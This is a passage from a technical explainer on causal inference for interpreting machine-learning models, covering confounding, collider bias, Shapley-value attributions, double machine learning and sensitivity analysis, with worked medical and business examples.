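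The order of events can help check this requirement. Zhao and Hastie examined 39,797 articles from the website Mashable, with 58 features each. Editors usually settle an article's title near the end of the publication process, so the title is unlikely to affect the other features. Articles with emotionally extreme titles got up to 30% more shares, but the effect estimated from partial dependence was at most 10%.

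**The other features must block every back-door path.** A path is a chain of arrows connecting X and Y, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into X. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives two ways a set of features can block a path. Either the set contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, or the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. The back-door criterion is met when the set blocks every back-door path and also satisfies the previous requirement, that it contains no effect of X.

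The analyst does not need to measure every variable on a path. In the graph

X ← A ← B → Y

adjusting for either A or B is enough. If the data contain neither, partial dependence mixes the effect of X with that of B. The earlier drug dose is an example: the best possible model's partial dependence rises by 0.3 per unit of dose, although the drug lowers later illness by 0.2.

**The data must overlap.** Each value of X being compared must occur with every combination of the other features. Suppose that only men had taken the drug in the example above. A model that adds separate contributions from drug and sex would predict the same effect for women as for men, and its partial dependence would show an effect of 6 points. A tree that used the drug only to split the men would predict no effect for women, and its partial dependence would show 3.1 points. The true effect is 5.0. Testing the models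 on held-out patients could not show which is better, because no woman in that group would have taken the drug either.

Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by adding up small changes in the prediction close to the observed cases. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* bases its scores on these plots. But the plots weight cases differently from partial dependence, so the two can differ even when the model is perfect. For the drug, an accumulated local effects plot would average the change in prediction over the patients who did not take it, most of whom were men, and show 5.5 points.

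**The intervention must be well defined.** Setting X must not change the process that generates any other variable. *The Effects of Interventions* points out that being assigned a drug may affect recovery differently from being forced to take it against one's religious objections. Some features cannot be changed separately. Loftus and colleagues mention data with population, GDP and GDP per person, where nobody can change one while holding the other two fixed.

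### Why randomisation removes confounding

If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, then nothing about the patients influences X. The causal graph has no arrow into X, so there are no back-door paths to block, even through variables that nobody measured. Sex and every other characteristic fixed before the toss are independent of X, which means that

P(Z = z | X = x) = P(Z = z)

The ordinary average and the back-door formula then have the same weights, so E[Y | X = x] equals E[Y | do(X = x)]. In the drug example, both groups would be 51% men on average, and their unadjusted recovery rates would be 83.2% and 78.2%.

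Assigning treatment by coin toss also ensures overlap, since every kind of patient can end up in either group. It does not protect against a poorly fitted model or against features measured after treatment. If a trial's data include blood pressure a week after the first dose and the model uses it, the model's response to the drug will leave out any effect the drug has through blood pressure.

Features sometimes vary independently without an experiment. The economy did in the subscription simulation, and the model's response to it was close to the true effect. Dillon and colleagues note that this is rare for the features of interest, but that analysts can often find independent features when the data contain some experiments.

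### House prices and air pollution

Zhao and Hastie applied this reasoning to the Boston Housing data, which David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld assembled in the 1970s to find out how much people would pay for clean air. For each of 506 areas, the data include the concentration of nitric oxides, the median house value, and other features such as crime, the number of rooms and the distance to the city centre.

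They assumed that pollution does not influence any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path between pollution and house prices. They call such assumptions their own subjective judgement.

They trained a random forest, boosted trees and Bayesian additive regression trees, which, like boosted trees, add up many small trees. All three models' partial dependence plots suggested that prices hardly respond to pollution until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. The Bayesian model's curve also had a strange shape between 0.6 and 0.7.

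Zhao and Hastie then drew a separate curve for each area, showing how the forest's prediction for that area changes with pollution. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. The curves were all similar and fell sharply near 0.67, so the forest had learned roughly the same response everywhere.

From these plots they concluded that house prices could be insensitive to air quality below a certain level of pollution. This conflicts with Harrison and Rubinfeld's assumption that the value of a house changes smoothly with air quality. They did not conclude that pollution above 0.67 lowers prices, because the drop might be due to remaining confounding, or pollution might be a proxy for something else. They recommend using such plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

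This caution is justified. The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use trees, which tend to produce flat stretches and sudden steps, and any missing confounder would bias all of them. The assumption that pollution affects no other feature is also doubtful. If richer people move away from polluted areas, then pollution partly determines the share of poorer residents, which is one of the features. Holding that share fixed would leave out some of pollution's effect on prices. The intervention is also vague, since a city could reduce nitric oxides by cutting traffic or by closing a factory, and these would affect house prices differently.

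### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods learned simple rules, including that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death.

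Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients in the data. According to the later account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was "probably" because asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

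If the doctors were right, the lower risk may even be a causal effect of having asthma under the hospitals' policy:

asthma → intensive care → survival

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to much better care, and the benefit of that care can outweigh the danger. A hospital that decides whom to send home is changing the care rather than the asthma, so it needs to know the risk for an asthmatic if it sends them home, written do(care = home). The model instead estimates the risk for an asthmatic who receives the usual care.

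Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die with their usual care. The model would correctly predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for the others. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with the asthmatics, and 30% of them would die.

Adding the type of care as a feature would probably not solve the problem, because the data would lack overlap. If almost no asthmatics were treated at home, the records contain almost no information about what happens to them there.

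Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, they worried that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model with some pairwise interactions on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and it learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for similar reasons.

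In an additive model, an expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term only makes asthma neutral, so to get the correct increase, the expert has to set it from medical knowledge. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from correlated features such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature can change the curves of the remaining features, and that readers should not interpret the model causally.

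### Is it safer to adjust when in doubt?

An analyst often doesn't know whether a feature is a confounder. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust for the feature, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split up real effects, while failing to adjust for a confounder tends to make nonexistent effects appear. Some statisticians similarly recommend adjusting for every variable whose value was fixed before treatment. Their rationale, as *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes it, is that any such variable might be a confounder, so adjusting for all of them minimizes the risk of hidden confounding.

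A disagreement between Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin tests this advice. Rubin had discussed adjusting for seat-belt use in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Pearl objected that the variables might form this graph:

smoking ← respect for social norms → seat-belt use ← concern for health → lung cancer

Suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer. Seat-belt use is a collider, so it blocks the only path between the two unless we adjust for it. Without adjustment, smoking and cancer are unrelated. Adjusting means comparing people who wear seat belts equally often. Among them, those with little respect for social norms must, on average, care more about their health, or they would wear seat belts less. They are also more likely to smoke. Adjusting for seat-belt use, which was meant to prevent spurious effects, therefore makes smoking appear to protect against cancer.

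Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the size of this bias for linear relations between variables with variance 1. If the four arrows have strengths a, b, c and d from left to right, the estimated effect after adjustment is

−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

With equally strong arrows, the formula gives these values:

| Strength of each arrow | Size of the false effect |
|---|---|
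| 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 |

If the variables are normally distributed, the partial dependence of a perfect flexible model has the same slope, even with unlimited data.

The bias from adjusting for the collider is tiny unless the arrows are strong, and Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is usually still the better choice. The case against adjusting also depends on the graph being exactly right. If the collider influences both the feature and the outcome, and every arrow has a strength of 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it. When all the arrows are equally strong, adjusting gives the smaller bias over about 75% of the possible range of strengths.

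They also doubt that the seat-belt graph is realistic. Family background probably affects both attitudes, and people who care about their health are probably less likely to smoke. Adding either relationship to the graph favours adjustment in most of the cases they examined. Pearl had acknowledged that the two attitudes might be related, but still expected adjustment to introduce bias and urged caution.

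Adjusting for a variable that affects only the feature can make the bias worse. In the earlier example of a useless drug, the dose was X = U + e, where U was illness on arrival, and later illness was Y = U + v. The best prediction of Y from X had a slope of 0.5, though the true effect was 0. Suppose e reflects how generously each doctor prescribes, and the hospital records it. Once a model adjusts for e, all the remaining variation in the dose comes from illness, and the false slope doubles to 1. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

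The advice fails most clearly for features that X may have influenced. Suppose a hospital assigns doses of another drug at random, and let U now be a patient's unrecorded general health. A fitness score a week later is Z = X + U, and recovery is Y = U, so the drug improves the score but not recovery. Without the score, a model correctly finds no relation between dose and recovery. With it, the best prediction is

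Y = Z − X

and partial dependence falls by 1 for each unit of dose. The drug appears harmful even though the hospital randomised it and the model predicts recovery perfectly. To avoid this error, the analyst has to know that the hospital measured fitness after giving the drug, and leave the score out of the model.

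## Why can one ranking not order features by causal effect?

Without the fitness score, the model estimates the drug's effect correctly but can't estimate the effect of fitness. A ranking has to score every feature, usually with one model. This causes problems even if the analyst has measured every relevant variable and the model predicts as well as any model could. Estimating the effects of different features can require adjusting for different variables, and the scores reflect direct effects rather than total ones. The scores also depend on how much each feature varies, and they leave out the direction and cost of a change.

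### Each effect needs its own adjustments

Let X affect M, and let M affect the outcome:

M = X + e

Y = M + v

Here X, e and v are independent standard normal variables. Raising either X or M by 1 raises Y by 1 on average. But the best prediction of Y is M itself, so M has a permutation importance of 4 and X has an importance of 0. Raskutti and colleagues use this chain without the noise e to show that a feature can affect the outcome and still add no information. Including e makes the example stricter because M is no longer a copy of X, so a perfect model cannot use X in its place.

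A model without M would get the effect of X right. That solution stops working for the whole ranking if X also affects Y directly, so that Y = M + X + v. Raising X by 1 now raises Y by 2, half of it through M, while raising M by 1 still raises Y by 1. With unlimited data, linear regressions give these coefficients:

| Features in the model | Coefficient of X (total effect 2) | Coefficient of M (total effect 1) |
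|---|---|---|
| X and M | 1 | 1 |
| X only | 2 | – |
| M only | – | 1.5 |

No single model can estimate both the effect of M and the total effect of X, because the first requires adjusting for X, which confounds M and Y, and the second requires leaving M out. In the model with both features, the permutation importance is 4 for M and 2 for X, although X's total effect is twice the effect of M.

Epidemiologists know this problem as the Table 2 fallacy. The second table of a medical paper often lists adjusted associations for several variables, all from one regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why readers should not compare them, using a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In their causal graph, age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the risk of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. A correct regression with all three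 variables gives the total effect of HIV. Its coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has through HIV, and its coefficient for age leaves out the effects through both smoking and HIV. Each total effect needs a different model:

| Total effect on stroke | Variables in the model |
|---|---|
| HIV | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | Smoking, age |
| Age | Age |

The coefficients can also differ in how much confounding affects them. Suppose an unmeasured variable affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV remains correct, because adjusting for smoking and age still blocks every back-door path. The coefficient for smoking is now confounded, and the coefficient for age is too, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured variable. A study can therefore correctly estimate the effect of the exposure it was designed to examine while the other coefficients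 in the same table are biased.

*Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues, 2018) reports that the practice remains common. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, says the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting at all. Westreich and Greenland are less strict and would accept a table that takes each total effect from its own model, or one that labels direct effects as direct. They also mention that researchers who study HIV and stroke without data on smoking need the direct effect of smoking to judge how biased their results might be.

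An importance ranking repeats the fallacy, since it adjusts every feature for all the others, and makes it harder to see by not listing the adjustments. In the subscription simulation, for example, each sales call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27, but only 0.035 of this is direct. Another 0.105 comes from the added interaction with the customer, and almost all the rest comes from making the customer feel more need for the product.

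For 82% of customers, the number of interactions equals the number of sales calls, so the two features are nearly interchangeable for prediction. Dillon and colleagues found that their model attributed most of the effect of sales calls to interactions. A second model, trained on sales calls alone, came closer to the true effect because the program draws the number of calls at random. The same approach would fail for interactions, because calls increase interactions and also promote renewal in other ways.

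Adjusting features for one another does no harm if no feature affects another. In an experiment that randomises every feature independently, one model can give the total effect of each. Otherwise, the analyst could train a separate model for each feature, as Westreich and Greenland suggest, but would need a causal graph to choose which variables to include in each model.

### Direct and total effects

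Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on a model's predictions. A natural direct effect is the change in the prediction when one feature changes but the features it affects keep their original values.

They propose a total dependence plot for the other case. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, sets one feature to a new value, and uses the causal model to recalculate the features that depend on it. The predictive model then makes a prediction for each altered observation, and the plot shows the average prediction.

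One of their simulations shows how far the two plots can differ:

M = X³/2 + noise

Y = M² − X²/2

where X and the noise are independent standard normal variables. For a perfect model, moving X from 0 to x changes the average prediction by −x²/2 directly, and by x⁶/4 − x²/2 in total:

| X moves from 0 to | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| 2 | −2 | +14 |

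The direct effect is always negative, while the total effect is negative for small changes and strongly positive for large ones. No single number can summarise both effects, or even the total effect alone.

The right column depends on the decision. In the earlier salary simulation, parents' income affected graduates' salaries partly through school funding. A government that wants to know how a tax credit for parents would change those salaries needs the total effect. If a law fixed every school's funding, the government would need the direct effect instead. Loftus and colleagues also consider an analyst who does not know whether income affects funding, and plot the range between the answers from the two possible causal graphs.

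Some direct effects describe changes that nobody could make. As Westreich and Greenland point out, the direct effect of age on stroke is the effect of growing older with smoking and HIV status held fixed. Keeping smokers smoking would be unethical, and nobody can guarantee that people without HIV will stay uninfected.

### The variation in the data

Suppose two independent features both affect the outcome directly:

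Y = X1 + 10 · X2 + noise

Raising X2 by 1 has ten times the effect of raising X1 by 1. Let X1 have a standard deviation of 10 and X2 one of 0.1. The earlier formula for linear models gives these permutation importances:

X1: 2 · 1² · 10² = 200

X2: 2 · 10² · 0.1² = 2

The feature with the smaller effect per unit is a hundred times as important. If X1 had a standard deviation of 0.1 at another site, its importance there would be 0.02 and the ranking would reverse, even though neither effect had changed.

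Permutation importance has a real advantage over coefficients, because it does not depend on the units of each feature. If someone recorded X2 in hundredths of the original unit, its effect per unit would fall from 10 to 0.1, but its permutation importance would stay at 2. Westreich and Greenland warn that units as small as years and cigarettes can make the coefficients of interaction terms misleadingly tiny, so they measure age in decades and smoking in packs a day. But a decision depends on how far someone can move each feature, and the spread in past data may be a poor guide to that. If a manager could raise either feature by 1 in its original units, raising X2 would do far more. The manager should still be cautious, because that increase is ten standard deviations for X2, and the data contain almost no cases near the new value.

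In the extreme case, a cause does not vary at all. If every patient in a hospital receives the same dose of an antibiotic, the dose cannot explain why some recover and others don't. Every importance score for the dose is zero, even if most of the patients would die without the antibiotic.

### Direction, intervention and cost

Permutation importance, leave-one-out importance and average absolute SHAP values do not show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the outcome. If Y = X1 − X2 + noise and the two features are independent with equal variances, they get the same score, even though raising X1 raises Y and raising X2 lowers it. Plots of individual SHAP values show a direction, but it is the direction of the association, which was wrong for discounts in the subscription simulation.

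A feature's rank also doesn't show whether anyone can change it. Age may come first in a model of disease, but nobody can change a person's age. A company choosing between interventions also needs to know their costs. In the subscription simulation, discount ranked in the top three and sales calls did not. Yet one more sales call raises a 50% chance of renewal to about 57%, compared with 54% for the maximum discount, and a call probably costs much less than that discount, which is half the subscription price.

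That result is partly due to the unmeasured need for the product. To see what a ranking would look like with complete data, we can turn to research on Shapley values in fully measured systems.

### Shapley values in known causal networks

In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) assume that the analyst has measured every variable in a causal network and that the model makes the best possible prediction from any set of features. They then compare each feature's Shapley value with its place in the network.

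It has been proved that if one feature makes another redundant for predicting the outcome, but not vice versa, the first has the higher Shapley value. In a causal chain, the variable nearer the outcome therefore always ranks higher. Suppose M = 3X + noise and Y = M + noise. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 3, while raising M by 1 raises Y by only 1, but M still ranks higher.

In another example, three independent causes A, B and C each have a variance of 4, and so does each noise term:

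Y = A + B + C + noise

S = A + B + C + other noise

S has no effect on Y. With explained variance as the value function, the scores are:

| Feature | Variance explained alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out, as a share of variance | Effect on Y per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 25% | 0.165 | 0.125 | 1 |
| S | 56% | 0.255 | 0 | 0 |

S ranks first because it combines information about all three causes in one number, which makes it very useful when some of them are missing. Leave-one-out importance ranks the features correctly in this case, but it would give zero importance to the upstream cause in a chain.

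In a third example, an indirect cause C has four equally likely values and strongly influences two yes-or-no variables, A and B. The outcome is likely when A and B match. C gets a Shapley value of 0.219, which is more than the two direct causes, A and B, get combined (0.090 each). This order is reasonable as a ranking by total effect, because setting C to a different value can move the chance of the outcome from 82% to 13%, while changing A alone moves it only from 47.5% to 52.5% on average. Ma and Tourani present the same result as a failure to reflect local causal structure.

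Ma and Tourani present the last two examples as proof that such rankings are possible, and leave open how often they occur in real data. *Markov-Boundary Consistent Feature Attribution* tries to correct the tendency to credit redundant features. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that contains all the information about the outcome. Crediting only the features in this set would remove S from the ranking, but the ranking would still not be causal, because the set includes direct effects of the outcome and excludes upstream causes.

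### Adding a causal graph to Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the causal Shapley values mentioned earlier, which use the model's average prediction after an intervention. To compute them, the analyst needs at least a partial causal order of the features and must state whether features at the same level in that order share a hidden cause or affect each other.

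Suppose X1 affects X2, and setting X1 to 1 raises the average of X2 from 0 to 0.8. The model is f(x1, x2) = x2, and both features equal 1 in the case to explain. Marginal Shapley values ignore the relation between the features. The asymmetric version considers only orders in which causes come before their effects:

| Quantity | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.6 |
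| Asymmetric causal Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Change in average prediction when someone sets only this feature to 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

None of the three methods matches the last row for both features, and no method of this kind could. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is 1 here, but the total effects add up to 1.8 because the effect of X1 passes through X2 and so counts twice.

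Causal Shapley values can still give more sensible explanations than marginal ones. Heskes and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict bike rentals in Washington and compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed them partly to the season, which affects the temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, but asymmetric values can be unstable. For a network that computes the XOR of two coin flips, assuming that one coin comes before the other changes the coins' values from 0.25 each to 0 and 0.5, even if neither coin affects the other.

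Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a different view of what it means to intervene on a model. According to Heskes and colleagues, they distinguish the numbers entered into a model from the features in the world. Entering a different season does not change the temperature in the next column, so in their view marginal values are correct for explaining the algorithm. Heskes and colleagues want to know how the prediction would change if the season itself changed. Both aims are reasonable, but they concern the model's prediction, not the number of bikes people would actually rent.

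### Effects on the prediction and effects on the outcome

A change in the world can alter a model's prediction without altering the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · D + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and D is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and breakfast has no effect on diabetes.

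A perfect model has to subtract the glucose that comes from breakfast. For a reading of 130, it predicts a 93% chance of diabetes if C was 35, 21% if C was 60 and 0.5% if C was 85. Carbohydrate is a suppressor here, like the weight of the glass in the honey example.

The causal Shapley value of carbohydrate is negative for large breakfasts, even with the correct graph. It averages carbohydrate's contributions over the two orders in which the features can be set. If carbohydrate comes first, setting it to a high value also raises glucose, and the average prediction stays at 15%, so the contribution is zero. If glucose comes first, its value is already fixed, and a large breakfast lowers the prediction. The negative value correctly describes how interventions on the features change the model's output, but a reader could easily conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

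Martin and Haufe's own score uses the outcome in place of the prediction. It measures how much observing one feature changes the expected outcome after an intervention on the others. This removes collider bias, and carbohydrate gets a score of zero. But the score does not rank features by their effects. Glucose still scores high because a high reading is evidence of diabetes, although lowering the reading would not cure anyone.

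Do-Shapley values come closer to a causal ranking. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use the value function

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

which contains the outcome itself. They prove that a feature gets zero if it is not a cause of the outcome, directly or indirectly, so carbohydrate and glucose both get zero. Their main example is an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. Ordinary SHAP either ignores that education leads to seniority, or treats a degree as if it could change the employee's age. Do-Shapley values avoid both errors.

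The method requires a full causal graph, and the data must determine the effect of intervening on every possible set of features. With 20 features there are more than a million sets. Parafita and colleagues train one causal model that can estimate all these effects, and they skip any set whose effect must equal that of a smaller set. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking the features one at a time is enough to tell whether the data determine all the effects, but both approaches still require the graph.

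Do-Shapley values also divide a fixed total. If Y equals X2 plus noise in the two-feature example above, they are again 0.4 and 0.6, while the total effects are 0.8 and 1. To calculate do-Shapley values, the analyst must first work out v for each feature alone. For X1 this is E[Y | do(X1 = 1)], and subtracting the average outcome gives the total effect of setting X1 to 1. Anyone who can compute do-Shapley values can therefore compare the features' total effects directly, for whatever changes are possible.

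## How can flexible models be used to estimate causal effects?

To estimate one feature's total effect, an analyst can decide which other variables confound it and use flexible models only to adjust for those confounders. Double machine learning works this way. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) developed its general theory in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*.

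### Double machine learning, step by step

Let X be the chosen feature, Y the outcome and Z the confounders. The simplest version of the method assumes

Y = θX + g(Z) + noise

X = m(Z) + other noise

where θ is the effect of raising X by 1, and g and m can have almost any shape. The analyst then takes three steps:

1. Train a flexible model to predict X from Z, and subtract its predictions from the actual values. Call what is left r_X.
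2. Train another flexible model to predict Y from Z, without using X. Call what is left r_Y.
3. Regress r_Y on r_X. The slope is the estimated effect:

θ̂ = Σ r_X · r_Y / Σ r_X²

In the earlier drug example, doctors gave larger doses to sicker patients, and each unit of dose lowered later illness by 0.2. Suppose the hospital now records illness on arrival, Z:

X = Z + e

Y = Z − 0.2X + v

The best prediction of the dose from Z is Z itself, which leaves e. The best prediction of Y from Z is 0.8Z, which leaves −0.2e + v. Regressing the second remainder on the first gives −0.2, the true effect. The method works because e is the part of the dose unrelated to how ill the patient was.

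### Why a single penalised model is biased

A simpler approach would be to estimate g(Z) with a flexible model, subtract it from Y, and regress the result on the dose itself. But flexible models need regularisation, which usually makes them miss part of g. If the estimate of g is 0.9Z instead of Z, the remaining 0.1Z is still correlated with the dose, so the regression attributes it to the drug and estimates an effect of −0.15.

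Double machine learning suffers much less from the same mistake. If both of its predictions are 10% too small, the remainders are 0.1Z + e and 0.08Z − 0.2e + v, and the slope is −0.19. The table shows the estimates for other amounts of shrinkage:

| Predictions too small by | Simpler approach | Double machine learning | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | −0.162 | −0.2 |
| 10% | −0.15 | −0.190 | −0.2 |
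| 5% | −0.175 | −0.198 | −0.2 |

Halving the shrinkage halves the error of the simpler approach but cuts the error of double machine learning to about a quarter, because the bias of double machine learning depends on the product of the two models' errors. Double machine learning uses what statisticians call an orthogonal score, an estimating formula whose result is almost unaffected by small mistakes in the models.

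The product of the two models' errors also matters for confidence intervals. With 10,000 cases, the random error of an estimated slope is roughly 1/√10,000 = 0.01, in suitable units. A flexible model might have a typical error of 0.1, and a bias of that size would be ten times the random error. The product of two such errors is only 0.01. If both models are somewhat more accurate than this as the data grow, the bias becomes negligible and the usual confidence intervals are valid.

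Chernozhukov and colleagues showed this difference in a simulation where g was a smooth function of a few variables, which should be easy to learn. With a random forest as the flexible model, the simpler approach was still badly biased, but the orthogonal version was approximately unbiased on the same data.

### Why the data must be split

Flexible models also fit some of the noise in their training cases. A model that memorises every outcome leaves remainders of zero, so the estimated effect is zero whatever the drug does. Milder overfitting also causes bias, and *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) warns that the analyst may not notice it.

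The solution is to calculate each case's remainders with models that were not trained on that case. The analyst might divide the data into five parts, train both models on four of them, and calculate remainders in the fifth. Repeating this for each part, which is called cross-fitting, produces remainders for every case. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) lists the method's three ingredients as an orthogonal score, accurate flexible models and sample splitting.

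None of these ingredients shows whether Z contains all the confounders, or whether some variable in Z is an effect of X. Overlap is easier to check, because r_X is close to zero when the confounders predict X almost perfectly. The data then contain little information about the effect.

### The subscription data again

Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to their simulated subscription business, adjusting each feature of interest for the other seven visible features. Ad spending has no effect on renewal in the simulation, and its estimated effect had a p-value of 0.85. With no true effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 85% of the time, so the result is not evidence of an effect.

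The method estimated that discounts have a large negative effect, although the true effect is small and positive. The estimate is wrong because the data don't include the customer's need for the product, which accounts for about a third of the variation in discounts. Adjusting for the observed features removes only part of this confounding, and the rest biases the final regression's estimate of the discount's effect.

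The output doesn't show which result is correct. To know that only the estimate for ad spending is reliable, the analyst must know that usage and the last upgrade are the only confounders of ad spending, and that discounts have a missing confounder, need.

As with partial dependence, adjusting for a variable that the chosen feature affects leaves out part of the feature's total effect. Dillon and colleagues add that adjusting for a variable that influences the feature but not the outcome does less harm, because it makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it if there is no hidden confounding.

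### Effects that differ between cases

A treatment's average effect can hide large differences between patients. A causal forest estimates how the effect varies with patients' other features. It resembles a random forest, but its trees split the data to separate patients with different treatment effects rather than different outcomes. To estimate the effect for one patient, the forest compares treated and untreated patients who often fall into the same final groups as that patient. Like double machine learning, it usually begins by subtracting the treatment and outcome values predicted from the confounders.

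Importance scores for a causal forest therefore show which features explain differences in the effect. A feature can be important in this sense without being a confounder, and vice versa. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfoundingSHAP* that if a confounder shifts the outcomes of treated and untreated cases equally, the shifts cancel and the confounder gets no importance.

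The earlier example with 700 patients comes close to this, because the drug raised recovery by 6 points among men and 4 among women. Sex has a different role in each of three questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does recovery differ between men and women? | 18 to 20 points |
| How much does the drug's effect differ between them? | 2 points |
| How much bias results from ignoring sex? | About −10 points |

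Variable importance in a predictive forest measures how much each feature helps predict the outcome. In a causal forest, it measures how much each feature helps predict the size of the treatment effect, which can help a hospital decide whom to treat first. But a high score does not show that changing the feature would change the effect. Age might be important only because older patients have weaker kidneys, which make the drug less effective. Causal forests also require data on every confounder, and the data cannot confirm that none is missing.

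### Which measured features cause the confounding?

ConfoundingSHAP, the method that Brockschmidt and colleagues propose, answers the third question in the table. For any set of features S, they define the remaining bias as the difference between two quantities:

- the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated cases with the same values of S
- the average effect of treatment among those cases, estimated by adjusting for all measured features

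This is the bias of the unadjusted comparison when S is empty, and it is zero by definition when S contains all the features. Shapley values divide the total bias among the features according to how much of it each one removes when added to S. In the drug example, sex is the only feature, so it accounts for all −10 points.

ConfoundingSHAP can assign importance to a feature that ordinary importance scores miss. Suppose a patient's general health affects two test results. Doctors choose the treatment using only the first result, and the outcome depends only on the second result and the treatment. Neither a model of treatment nor a model of the outcome needs general health as an input if it has the test results. But adjusting for general health alone would remove the confounding, so general health can have a large ConfoundingSHAP value.

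In simulated data with 17 features, the method ranked the five true confounders highest in repeated runs. Brockschmidt and colleagues also changed the treatments and outcomes in data from a randomised HIV trial to create artificial confounding, and the method identified the features responsible. With the original randomised treatments, all the values were close to zero.

They then applied the method to a study of heart catheters in intensive care, with death within 30 days as the outcome. A score for how severely ill the patient was came out as a strong confounder, which makes medical sense, and the patient's ID number had a value near zero. The true confounding in this study is unknown, so these results are plausible but don't prove that the method works. A value near zero can also arise because a feature adds bias to some adjustment sets and removes it from others. Because the method assumes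 that adjusting for all measured features is correct, it cannot reveal a confounder that nobody measured.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. As Brockschmidt and colleagues describe it, the analyst assumes a limit on the strength of unmeasured confounding, rather than assuming there is none, and calculates the range of effects that this limit allows.

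The formula from *Long Story Short* in an earlier section makes this concrete. Return to the hospital that did not record illness on arrival, where the estimated effect of the dose was +0.3. Could a hidden variable explain all of it? The dose has a variance of 2, and the variance of later illness that the dose leaves unexplained is 1.5. If the hidden variable explains the same share r of both, the largest possible bias is

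r/√(1 − r) · √(1.5/2)

This reaches 0.3 when r is about 0.29. A variable that explains 29% of both variances could therefore produce the whole estimate even if the drug had no effect. Illness on arrival was a stronger confounder than that, which is why the estimate had the wrong sign.

Analysts can calculate the 29% threshold from the data, but the data can't show whether a hidden variable that strong exists. Analysts often compare the threshold with the strongest confounder they have measured. If that is age, and age explains 3% of each variance, a hidden variable would have to explain about ten times as much to reach the threshold. This comparison is useful only if the hidden confounders are not much stronger than the measured ones, and in the subscription business they were much stronger.

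### Creating or finding randomness

When important confounders are missing, Dillon and colleagues recommend creating or exploiting randomness in the feature of interest. A randomised experiment, such as assigning discounts by lottery, is the most reliable option. Flexible models are still useful in an experiment. They can make the estimate more precise by predicting part of the outcome from features measured beforehand, and they can estimate how the effect varies.

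If the company cannot assign the treatment itself, it may be able to assign an encouragement. Suppose it emails a random half of its customers to suggest a new product feature. Of those who get the email, 30% use the feature and 64% renew. Of the others, 10% use it and 60% renew. The email is an instrument, and the estimated effect of using the feature is

(64% − 60%) / (30% − 10%) = 20 percentage points

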